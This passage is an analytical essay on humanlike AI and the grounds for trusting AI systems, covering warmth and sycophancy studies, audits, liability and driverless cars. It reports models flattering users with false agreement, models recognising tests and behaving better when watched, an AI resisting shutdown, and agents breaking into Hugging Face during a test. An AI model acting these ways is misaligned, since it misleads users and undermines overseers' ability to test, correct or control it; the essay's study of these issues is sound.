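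Steven Byrnes, who studies how future AI might resemble the brain, would build in humanlike motives at a deeper level. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does, by pursuing whatever its designers have made rewarding. He reasons that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently humanlike AI should be able to as well, and that if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build.

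Byrnes focuses on two human drives. "Sympathy reward" makes us feel good when other people do. On its own, it might lead a powerful AI to strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. "Approval reward" makes us feel good when others think well of us, or would if they knew what we were doing. Byrnes thinks pride and respect for social norms grow out of it, so it might supply what the commenter on Carlsmith's essay found missing from current training. But an AI that simply wanted admiration might brainwash people to get it. Byrnes would like an AI that takes pride in being honest, even when honesty makes it unpopular. He expects this plan to fail, though he likes the alternatives even less.

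### People as a model for AI

Many people deceive others, and some of those who gain great power use it to dominate. An AI that was humanlike in every respect could do the same. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) observe in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* that human groups have bad traits with a very long evolutionary history. People often make immoral individuals their leaders and follow them enthusiastically. Dietrich and colleagues think AI can best make up for our biases where it is unlike us. They want it to resemble us mainly in being a good team player, one that knows when to ask for help and cares about other people's goals as well as its own.

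They also object to humanlike AI for the machine's sake. An AI with a human psychology could probably suffer and would probably fear death, and a company that built one to do its work would in effect be building a slave. Even someone who doubts that a machine could suffer has a reason not to build an AI that fears death, since it would have a motive to resist being switched off.

Byrnes takes seriously the possibility that humanlike motives would fail in a very powerful AI. When he is tempted to lie, he often imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence might be sure that nobody could ever catch it. If human honesty depends on some risk of exposure, then copying human motives would fail when the AI became powerful enough for its honesty to matter most. As a counterexample, he cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power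 in Singapore. He also worries about lying even when the other person wouldn't mind, which suggests that his honesty has more to do with pride than with fear. He tentatively thinks that good motives can survive a huge imbalance of power, but that they won't do so automatically.

Supporters of humanlike motives can answer that nobody proposes to copy all of them. Byrnes would leave out bloodlust, teenage angst and the pursuit of status. Anthropic wants Claude to be considerably more honest than many people think they need to be, and to avoid even white lies, such as saying you love a disappointing present. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approves in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, saying that an AI's honesty has to go "all the way". *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the constitution also ranks the parties whose instructions Claude should heed,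 with Anthropic first, then the businesses that use Claude, then individual users. The constitution gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say.

Carlsmith notes that humans generally resist both death and brainwashing. Developers who want a corrigible AI, one that lets them change its values or shut it down, therefore need it to be very unlike a person in at least this respect. This could be difficult if Marks and colleagues are right that an AI's character is drawn from the characters in human writing, because most of those characters would fight for their lives.

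## What a humanlike manner does to trust

Users can't inspect an AI's motives, but they notice its manner from the first message. If a friendly manner were enough to make people trust a system, companies could easily win trust whether or not their systems deserved it.

### Why a friendly manner might produce trust

Psychologists use "warmth" to mean how well-intentioned someone seems. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites evidence that people judge AI systems on warmth too. A phrase such as "I'm so sorry, that sounds hard" suggests that the speaker means well, and a name and the word "I" suggest that there is a speaker. A pause before answering can also help, because it makes the speaker seem to be thinking. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory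 that people apply what they know about other people to a system that appears to understand and plan. It also cites an experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had humanlike features.

Developers don't deliberately choose all of these cues. In Ball's *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (2026), Joanna Bryson says that "I" is hard to avoid because most of the text that models learn from is in the first person.

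Between people, some of these cues are worth heeding. A colleague who is guessing often sounds hesitant. But a chatbot can sound equally kind and fluent whether it is right or wrong. A cue tells us something about an answer only if it accompanies right answers more often, or less often, than wrong ones:

odds of being right, given the cue = odds of being right × (share of right answers with the cue) / (share of wrong answers with the cue)

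Suppose a chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time, and it begins 90 per cent of its right answers and 90 per cent of its wrong ones with a sympathetic phrase. Its sympathetic answers are then right 80 per cent of the time, the same as its other answers, so a user has no reason to trust them more.

### Testing humanlike chatbots in ten countries

In two studies with 3,500 people in total, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested whether a humanlike manner makes people trust a chatbot more. All of the researchers worked at the time for Google, which sells chatbots.

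In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language, on everyday topics such as food. They knew it was an AI, but 68 per cent rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75 per cent rated it as conscious. The question itself may explain much of the second figure. When people described in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness. Far more mentioned how well the conversation flowed (32 per cent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 per cent) or how fast it replied (22.5 per cent).

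The second study used these answers to design four versions of the chatbot, and 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States each talked to one of them. Two versions had a humanlike design, with a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language and replies that varied in length and speed. The other two had a machinelike design, with a robot emoji and a fast, neutral delivery. In each pair, one chatbot was sociable, with warm replies and friendly follow-up questions, and the other was factual and focused on the task. The table shows how much more humanlike people rated each version than the least humanlike one, on a five-point scale.

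| | Factual conversation | Sociable conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Machinelike design | baseline | +0.181 |
| Humanlike design | +0.204 | +0.386 |

The combined effect of the two changes was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The changes made the chatbot seem more humanlike, but people did not rate it as more intelligent or competent.

To measure trust, the researchers gave each person 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The number sent was tripled, and the chatbot decided how much to give back, so people who expected a fair return had a reason to send more. On average, people sent almost exactly as many points to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations (*p* = 0.969). Further tests ruled out a difference as large as a fifth of a standard deviation. Survey answers also showed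 no significant overall rise in trust. But people did send more messages to the most humanlike version, by a quarter of a standard deviation.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust failed to rise because people didn't think the friendlier chatbot was more capable or more aligned with their goals. This is plausible, but the game was an odd test of whether people would believe a chatbot. The researchers told people that its goal was to maximise its own points, then measured whether they expected it to share.

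Results in some countries differed from the average. Brazilians said they trusted the more humanlike chatbot more, whereas Japanese participants reported less trust in the version that combined humanlike design with factual conversation. These findings are uncertain because only about 100 people in each country used each version, and because the study made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the baseline on six outcomes in six countries. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about five significant results. Even the rise in perceived human-likeness was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, although the paper's abstract reports it for every country.

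The chatbot was also a 2024 model that communicated only in text. A current model with a convincing voice might have a larger effect, especially on someone who wanted medical advice rather than a chat about food. Although trust didn't rise, people may have trusted all four versions too much.

### Fluent text without a persona

Even the most machinelike version wrote fluently, and fluency can influence trust without a name or a friendly tone. Mao and colleagues tested this with a translation tool that had no voice, avatar or personality. They showed 306 people a source text beside one of two translations, one easier to read and the other keeping more of the original. For simple stories, people rated the more faithful translation higher for quality. For difficult literary and philosophical prose, they did not reliably prefer either. Their trust in the tool followed a similar pattern.

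People seem to reward accuracy when they can recognise it. When the text is too hard to check, having the original on the screen may not help. Removing a chatbot's name and emoji would not make the text easier to check.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warmer can also make it less accurate, so a designer may not be able to change a model's manner without affecting the quality of its answers.

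The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes an experiment on five models. Researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style. The instructions asked for replies that sounded like the user's closest and most supportive friend but kept every fact unchanged. The researchers trained the five models on the rewritten replies, then tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

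The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. On average, warmth training added 7.43 percentage points to the error rate. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points.) The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. It also depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors from warmth training |
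|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 points |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.24 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In one of the researchers' examples, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives a more dangerous example. Most models call the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

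The warmth seems to have caused the extra errors, rather than retraining in general. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so a company that ran only those tests could easily miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be.

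Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn this from human writing. People often soften hard truths or tell white lies to stay on good terms, so warmth and agreement may tend to go together in what they write. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that training one trait can change a model's whole character.

If warmth training makes a model less accurate but users trust it as much as before, their trust becomes less well calibrated, unless they trusted it too little to begin with. A friendly manner can therefore do harm even if Schimmelpfennig and colleagues are right that it doesn't generally increase trust.

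The size of the effect in current products is uncertain. The five models date from 2024, and large companies may use training methods that balance warmth and accuracy better. Messages that combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question may also be rare. But the problem has occurred outside the laboratory. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because it had made the model more sycophantic.

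### Grok's "apology"

In January 2026, news outlets around the world reported that Elon Musk's company xAI was fixing its chatbot Grok, which people had used to make sexualised images of women and underage girls. Newsweek's headline said that Grok had apologised. According to Ball, xAI had issued no such statement. When Reuters asked the company for comment, it got only the stock reply, "legacy media lies". The reporters then seem to have mistaken a post by Grok on the social network X for a fuller answer from the company. Other outlets adapted the Reuters story, which Reuters later amended.

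The post expressed deep regret for one of the images, blamed "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Grok wrote the post because a user had asked for a "heartfelt apology".

When a company's spokesperson apologises, we can usually infer that somebody has looked into what happened and that the company has committed to doing something about it. Neither inference held here, because Grok could not investigate anything and xAI had promised nothing. Readers who believed the headlines would have thought the company had accepted responsibility when it had not. The writer Parker Molloy, whom Ball quotes, called this kind of framing a gift to companies that would rather not answer for their products' failures.

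Warmth only partly explains the mistake. The post was also written like a press statement and came from an account that looked official. Reporters could have avoided the error by asking xAI whether the post was an official company statement.

Ball describes a similar mistake by lawyers for two publishers, who accused Google of training its Gemini model on copyrighted books. Their evidence included a quote from Gemini "confirming" that it had learned from a particular novel. A person usually knows whether she has read a book, so her admission would be good evidence. Gemini has no access to its training data and can produce the same sentence whether or not it is true. Its ability to reproduce long passages of the novel word for word would be much better evidence.

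### The case for a humanlike manner

This is no reason to make chatbots sound like robots. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76 per cent of people wanted an AI even more humanlike than the one they had just used. The qualities they noticed most, conversational flow and a grasp of their point of view, also help people explain what they need. This supports the weak form of the claim about manner, that people find it easier to work with a system that behaves in familiar ways. It doesn't support the strong form, because people trusted the least humanlike chatbot with as much money as the most humanlike one.

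A humanlike manner could help people judge an answer if its cues depended on how likely the answer was to be right. Suppose a chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time said "I'm not sure" in 10 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Answers with the phrase would be right 50 per cent of the time, and answers without it about 86 per cent. Users would need no training to understand the phrase, because they already know it from hearing people use it. A pause could work the same way if the chatbot paused only when it was unsure.

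These cues would be only as good as the model's estimate of its own reliability, which Shi and colleagues found to be a rather weak guide. A company would also have to keep the phrase even if customers preferred a chatbot that sounded sure of itself.

Warmth may be compatible with accuracy too. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding models for both at once, or training them on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. They don't know whether either would work.

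### China's rules on humanlike services

China's rules on "anthropomorphic" AI services, which came into force on 15 July 2026, directly regulate humanlike manner. The law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated the full text into Japanese. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they also provide such interaction.

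Companies may still offer humanlike companions, and the rules even encourage them for elderly people. But a provider must not flatter users into emotional dependence, manipulate them into unreasonable decisions, or aim to replace their social contact with other people. When users want to leave, it must let them go promptly, without prolonging the conversation. Minors may not have virtual relatives or partners, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other services of this kind. If a user appears to be at risk of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

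Providers must also tell users that they are dealing with an AI, remind them more prominently if they show signs of dependence, and warn them about how long they have been using the service after every two hours of continuous use. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) quotes a law professor, Chen Liang, who expects the rules to push companies away from maximising engagement.

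Telling people that they are talking to an AI won't necessarily stop them from treating it as a person. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told their participants that the chatbot was an AI, and most still found it humanlike. But a label saying that the chatbot wrote the post at a user's request might have prevented the Grok mistake.

The rules cover the accuracy of a service's answers in less detail. Providers must assess safety when they launch a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. The assessment must cover how the provider handles emergencies and how long people use the service, among other things, but accuracy isn't on the list. A provider could therefore meet all the listed requirements without checking whether making its chatbot warmer had made it less accurate.

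## What evidence can justify trust in an AI

Critics of the claim that AI must become humanlike offer five reasons for trust that don't require a system to resemble a person: a record of good performance, knowledge of how the system works, limits on what it may do, checks by outsiders, and people who will answer for its failures. A chatbot's kindness is not a sensible reason to trust it, because kindness is no evidence that its answers are right.

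### Trust that follows the evidence

The philosopher O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that the sensible aim is for people to trust the trustworthy and no one else, not simply to trust more. The savers who gave their money to the swindler Bernard Madoff trusted too much.

Opinion polls do little to justify trust in an AI. In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill cites a 2007 British poll in which 90 per cent of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18 per cent said the same of journalists. A patient can't learn from the poll whether her own doctor is honest. O'Neill also mocks advertisements claiming that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong. Trustworthiness is much harder to measure than trust, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide that they can't be trusted.

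Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a system "warranted" if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic program because its interface looks expensive. The program may well be good, since a company that can afford designers can often afford good engineers too. But she would trust it just as much if somebody made its diagnoses worse, so her trust is unwarranted even if the program never misdiagnoses a patient.

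This definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, secretly make it better or worse, and measure their trust again. If a program's accuracy falls from 90 to 60 per cent and users still rate their trust in it at four out of five, their trust depends on something other than its accuracy.

### What a track record proves

We often trust a doctor because she has made many correct diagnoses, even if we couldn't follow her reasoning. A machine can earn trust in the same way. Suppose a hospital tries a program on 3,000 independent cases and it gets them all right. If the program's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of getting through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance at 5 per cent:

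(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Suppose a hospital tests a program on 3,000 cases and it makes no mistakes. A program with a failure rate above about 0.1 per cent would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score, so the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below that level.

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
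|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Whether a failure rate of 0.1 per cent is good enough depends on how often people use the program and how much harm a failure does. A chatbot that answers a million medical questions a day could stay within that limit and still get nearly 1,000 of them wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the hospital made its 3,000 cases by rewording 30 patient histories 100 times each, and the program treats every version of a history alike, it has in effect passed only 30 tests, and the limit rises to nearly 10 per cent.

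More importantly, the limit applies only to cases like those tested. Suppose the hospital tested the program only on adults, so the 3,000 results can't show that it fails on one child in 20. If a tenth of the hospital's patients are children, the program's overall failure rate is about 0.6 per cent, six times the limit, even if it fails on only one adult in 1,000.

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that someone who trusts a system because of its record is trusting the way people tested it. The test cases must represent the cases that will come later, and the score must measure what the user cares about. The second condition can be hard to meet even with perfect data. Fairness, for example, has several mathematical definitions, and no program can satisfy them all, so a program that passes a test based on one definition may still be unfair in a sense that matters to the person it turns down.

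Records from real use are more representative than designed tests, but they may contain few of the rare cases that matter most. A hospital therefore needs both. It can use designed tests to check how the program handles children, then use its own records to check whether the program's performance on the wards matches the test results.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend trust of this kind under the name "computational reliabilism". They think doctors can be justified in believing a program's results because a reliable process produced them, even if nobody can follow the process. They take over four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

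- developers have checked the program against known solutions and experimental data
- its results don't depend on some accidental feature of the model
- similar methods have a history of success
- experts have examined and approved it

These signs are useful because they don't all depend on one set of tests. But a program that is reliable in one setting may be less reliable in another. Durán and Jongsma point out that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

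### Systems that recognise a test

People and machines can behave differently when they are being tested. A learner driver checks her mirrors more often with an examiner beside her, and Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Language models have also learned to recognise tests, though nobody programmed them to.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take "covert actions", such as hiding relevant information from the people they worked for. In tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear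 when a model thinks nobody is testing it.

Later measurements suggest that the problem persists. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. The true share could be higher, because a model may suspect a test without saying so. When Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, the model talked about being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's motives without substantial further experiments.

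A model's track record is weaker evidence if the model recognises some of its tests, and we can calculate how much weaker. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 2,700 of them, and would have behaved well in those however it usually behaves. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, so the upper limit we can put on its failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If it recognises all 3,000, we can't put any limit on the rate. In practice, the testers don't know which tests it recognised.

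An ordinary program that reads X-rays can't recognise a test, so developers needn't worry that it will behave well just to pass one. That worry is greatest for models that can reason about their situation and might gain something by misleading their testers. Developers can make tests more realistic or study how a model behaves in real use, where it would be wrong to suspect a test. But if they fear that a model will try to seize power, they can't safely wait for real use to reveal it.

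### Knowing how a system works

Someone who understands how a system works may be able to foresee a failure that no test has triggered. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's software adjusted its angle, relying heavily on one sensor. When the sensor wrongly signalled that the nose was too high, the software pushed it down. Thousands of flights with a working sensor would have been poor evidence about what would happen when it broke, but an engineer who read the design could have asked that question.

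Jacovi and colleagues say that a user gains this kind of trust only if she understands the system's true reasoning and it matches her idea of good reasoning. A reader of film reviews doesn't need to be an expert to see that a program shouldn't judge them by counting commas. But a patient may follow every step of a simple program for choosing chemotherapy without knowing whether the steps are sensible. She needs an expert to assess them, and must then decide whether to trust the expert.

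Explanations can also be wrong. Developers sometimes use a second program to explain the first, for example by colouring the parts of an X-ray that seem to have influenced its answer. Durán and Jongsma question why anyone should believe the second program. If its workings are obscure too, the doctor has two programs to worry about, so somebody has to test the explanation as well as the answer. Durán and Jongsma still count such explanations as one more sign of reliability, but not a sufficient one.

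Doctors have long used treatments they couldn't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Surgeons used to prefer removing as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because of a convincing theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. Patients had better grounds for trusting aspirin, even without an explanation, than for trusting the operation.

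A doctor should therefore not give up a more accurate program just because a less accurate one is easier to explain. But the aspirin case depends on one dose being much like the next. When a system will be used in situations where nobody has tested it, its users have a greater need for someone who understands how it works.

### Whether people are any easier to understand

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that we demand more explanation of machines than of people. When a loan officer gives reasons for turning someone down, nobody asks him to describe what happened in his brain. Yet he may have decided in the first few seconds because the applicant was unshaven. People are often mistaken about their own motives and invent sensible reasons afterwards.

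In 2018, a House of Lords committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as medicine and finance, even if it was less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues call this a double standard. They think a machine should usually give the kind of reason we accept from a person, such as "your income is too low for a loan of this size", rather than an account of its internal calculations.

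Experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that the public shares the double standard. People demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this is because we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide.

Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the double standard of demanding more explanation for machines' decisions than for people's. In everyday terms, the Boeing software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. We accept this kind of reason from people, but an investigator needs to know about the sensor to work out what to repair. Engineers can also inspect and change a design far more easily than they can a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh think this control makes us more responsible for what machines do.

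The two sides are closer than they seem, because both accept that we should make decisions as transparent as we can when doing so sacrifices little. They also have different audiences in mind. The applicant needs a reason she can understand and dispute, while the investigator needs to know how the program is designed. A lender could provide both without choosing a less accurate program. The hard cases are those in which only an obscure program is accurate enough. If someone would reject the program for being obscure, it is fair to reply that the loan officer's reasoning is obscure too.

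### Short records and a shared nature

Supporters of resemblance have a stronger argument than the one about explanations. Suppose a learner drives through 40 junctions on her driving test without a serious mistake. By the same calculation as before, the examiner can be 95 per cent confident only that she makes such a mistake at fewer than one junction in 14. Nobody would give her a licence on that evidence alone.

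A driving examiner can pass a learner after watching her handle 40 junctions because he already knows a great deal about people. She has spent at least 17 years learning that children run after balls and that wet floors are slippery, and she doesn't want to die, so the test only has to show that she can handle a car. If a machine drove through the same junctions, the examiner could assume almost nothing about it beyond what he had seen. It might handle all 40 perfectly and still fail when it met a cyclist carrying a ladder.

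Hill makes a similar point against Zerilli and colleagues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He grants that people are as opaque as machines, but argues that our hidden processes evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, whereas developers build AI systems from different data, for different purposes, and change them quickly. We can predict that a person will duck when somebody swings a bat at her, even if we don't know why she does. Hill adds that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while an AI might discriminate in new ways that are harder to find.

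This seems right about short records. It explains why 40 junctions can justify trust in a person when even 3,000 cases may not be enough for a machine. But the examiner's confidence comes from a very long record of how people behave, and he could in principle have such a record of something that wasn't human. A pharmacist, for example, will sell a tablet she has never tested because others from the same batch passed.

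Two copies of the same program are more alike than any two people, so 3,000 tests of one copy are evidence about how all the others will behave in similar conditions. Watching a learner driver handle 40 junctions gives an examiner very little evidence about how her sister drives. The drawback of identical copies is that they share the same faults and may all fail on the same day. An update can also make the earlier test results obsolete.

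Hill says that if there were one kind of AI that changed as slowly as we do, and long observation had shown it to be equally predictable, there might be no relevant difference between it and us. He requires a decision-maker's hidden processes to be stable, uniform and safe. People meet the first two conditions fairly well, and so could a machine. His argument therefore supports the weak form of the claim, that resemblance to humans lets us trust an AI on less evidence.

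### Limits on use

When people know little about a system, they can restrict what it does. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital could use such a program to find patients who were likely to die despite the usual treatment. But if the hospital used it to decide who could safely go home, it would send away asthma patients who badly needed care.

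Regulators approve a drug for particular diseases, and they could similarly approve a program for particular decisions. A hospital would then need evidence only about those decisions. Even for an approved use, a reliable prediction may not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Even if the program is right about the risk, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both groups would say they were putting safety first.

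A limit can also reduce the cost of failure. If a program may send payments of up to £50, and it sends fewer than one in 1,000 to the wrong account, the average loss is less than 5p a payment. Its owner doesn't need to know how it chooses the account, but she must also limit the total it can send, in case it makes 10,000 wrong payments in an afternoon.

Limits work badly for a general chatbot because its makers sell it as able to help with almost anything. A company can write "not for medical use" on the screen, but people will still ask about their chest pains. A limit is even weaker if the software might get around it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Users then need evidence that the limit will hold, as well as evidence about the system.

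### What an audit can establish

Most people can't test a program or inspect its design, so they depend on someone who can. O'Neill says that systems of accountability, such as audits and school inspections, have two uses. They give institutions a reason to behave well and give everyone else evidence about whom to trust, though a system can fail at either.

If auditors reward the wrong thing, they can make performance worse. O'Neill describes tick-box checks that lead staff to focus on the checklist instead of the patient, and exam targets that distort the education they are supposed to measure. A developer whose licence depended on one safety test would be similarly tempted to train its model to pass that test.

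Audits can also produce evidence that most people can't use. A 400-page technical report may be accurate, but it won't help a parent decide whether to let her child use a chatbot. A single grade would be easier to understand, but it would hide the assumptions behind it. O'Neill noticed that polls generally reported falling trust over the same 20 or 30 years in which institutions faced stricter accountability. This is some evidence against the idea that more paperwork produces more trust, though it doesn't prove that audits cause distrust.

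Illinois' SB 315 (2026) applies auditing to AI developers. An auditor who can see a developer's records and interview its staff can establish whether it followed its own safety procedures, ran the tests it claimed to have run and reported bad results as well as good ones. Without an audit, outsiders have only the developer's word. A developer also has a reason to make more careful public claims if it knows an auditor will compare them with its records.

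But a clean audit of a company's procedures would not establish that the procedures were good enough. A company could promise to run ten weak tests, run all ten and pass its audit. The audit also would not show that the model was safe in untested situations, or that it had not recognised the tests. If the developer released a new version a month later, the audit would provide little evidence of how that version behaved.

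An auditor who ran her own tests could establish more, especially if the developer didn't know in advance what they were. Her results would still have the limits of any track record. The public would also need a reason to trust the auditor, which is harder to provide if the developer chooses and pays her. Jacovi and colleagues note that an expert who vouches for a system may not be harmed if it fails. Making the auditor liable for careless work would at least give her something to lose.

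### People who answer for failures

When nobody can predict every failure, it matters who will be held liable. Philosophers who think a machine can't betray us usually agree that its makers can. Those makers can also lose money or licences, and occasionally go to prison. A developer that has to compensate the people its product harms has a reason to look for faults before anyone is hurt.

Some critics fear that opaque programs will leave nobody responsible, because a doctor can't answer for a result she doesn't understand. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners without knowing exactly how they work. A doctor can likewise answer for choosing to use a program, and its manufacturer can answer for faults hidden from her.

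The threat of a penalty is evidence that a company wants to avoid failures, but not that it knows how. The threat also weakens as the possible harm grows. A company worth £1 billion can't pay for £100 billion of damage, so its shareholders may care little about the last £99 billion. And compensation is no use if a very powerful AI escapes human control. Liability works best for harms that are common enough to insure against and small enough to repair, like those from most car crashes.

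### Driverless cars

All five grounds apply to driverless cars. Unlike a human driver, their software watches every direction at once and never gets drunk or tired. It can also make mistakes that a careful driver would not. Its safety can still be compared with that of human drivers, because people have recorded crashes for decades.

Kusano and colleagues, in a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), compared crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis with those involving human drivers. The taxis had covered 56.7 million miles by the end of January 2025. The researchers adjusted the human figures to match the places and types of road where the taxis drove. Per mile, the taxis had 96 per cent fewer crashes between vehicles at junctions with a reported injury (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians,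 cyclists and motorcyclists. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for the taxis than for human drivers.

Waymo's record is impressive, although the company employs the researchers who studied it and supplied the mileage data. The crash reports came from the American road safety regulator's public database, so outsiders can check much of the work.

The record is much weaker on deaths, which are rare per mile. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of 3/*n*, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower. The Waymo study covered 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of that. Researchers can only infer from the fall in serious crashes that deaths have probably fallen too.

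The results also come from particular cities and the software the taxis used at the time, so they are poor evidence about driving in snow in Aberdeen, or about another company's cars. Even in familiar cities, a good average safety record can hide a repeated mistake. In December 2025, Waymo announced a software recall because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped with their warning lights on. Human drivers do this too, but a careful driver knows why the bus has stopped. Once engineers have corrected the software, they can update every car, whereas a driving instructor can't correct every driver.

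Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard that fits this kind of evidence. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making Britain's roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. A car can meet this standard while steering, seeing and planning in ways that no person could, because the standard compares its safety with a human driver's, not its methods.

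Parliament's careful-driver standard is higher than the one in the crash study, because average human figures include people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Suppose careful drivers have half as many crashes as the average. A car with 30 per cent fewer crashes than the average would then be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. A car with 90 per cent fewer would easily meet Parliament's standard. Applying that standard requires an estimate of how often careful drivers crash, which is difficult to make because police reports don't record how careful drivers usually are.

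The Act provides safeguards beyond the record. Regulators can authorise a vehicle to drive itself only in certain places or conditions, and a company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. The company must give regulators safety information, and withholding it or giving false information can be a crime. Independent inspectors can investigate incidents to find out what went wrong without having to assign blame.

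A passenger can have good grounds for trusting a self-driving car to take her across town without knowing how it perceives the road or having any reason to think it cares about her. She has such grounds if regulators have checked the company's safety figures and the streets are like those where the company collected them.
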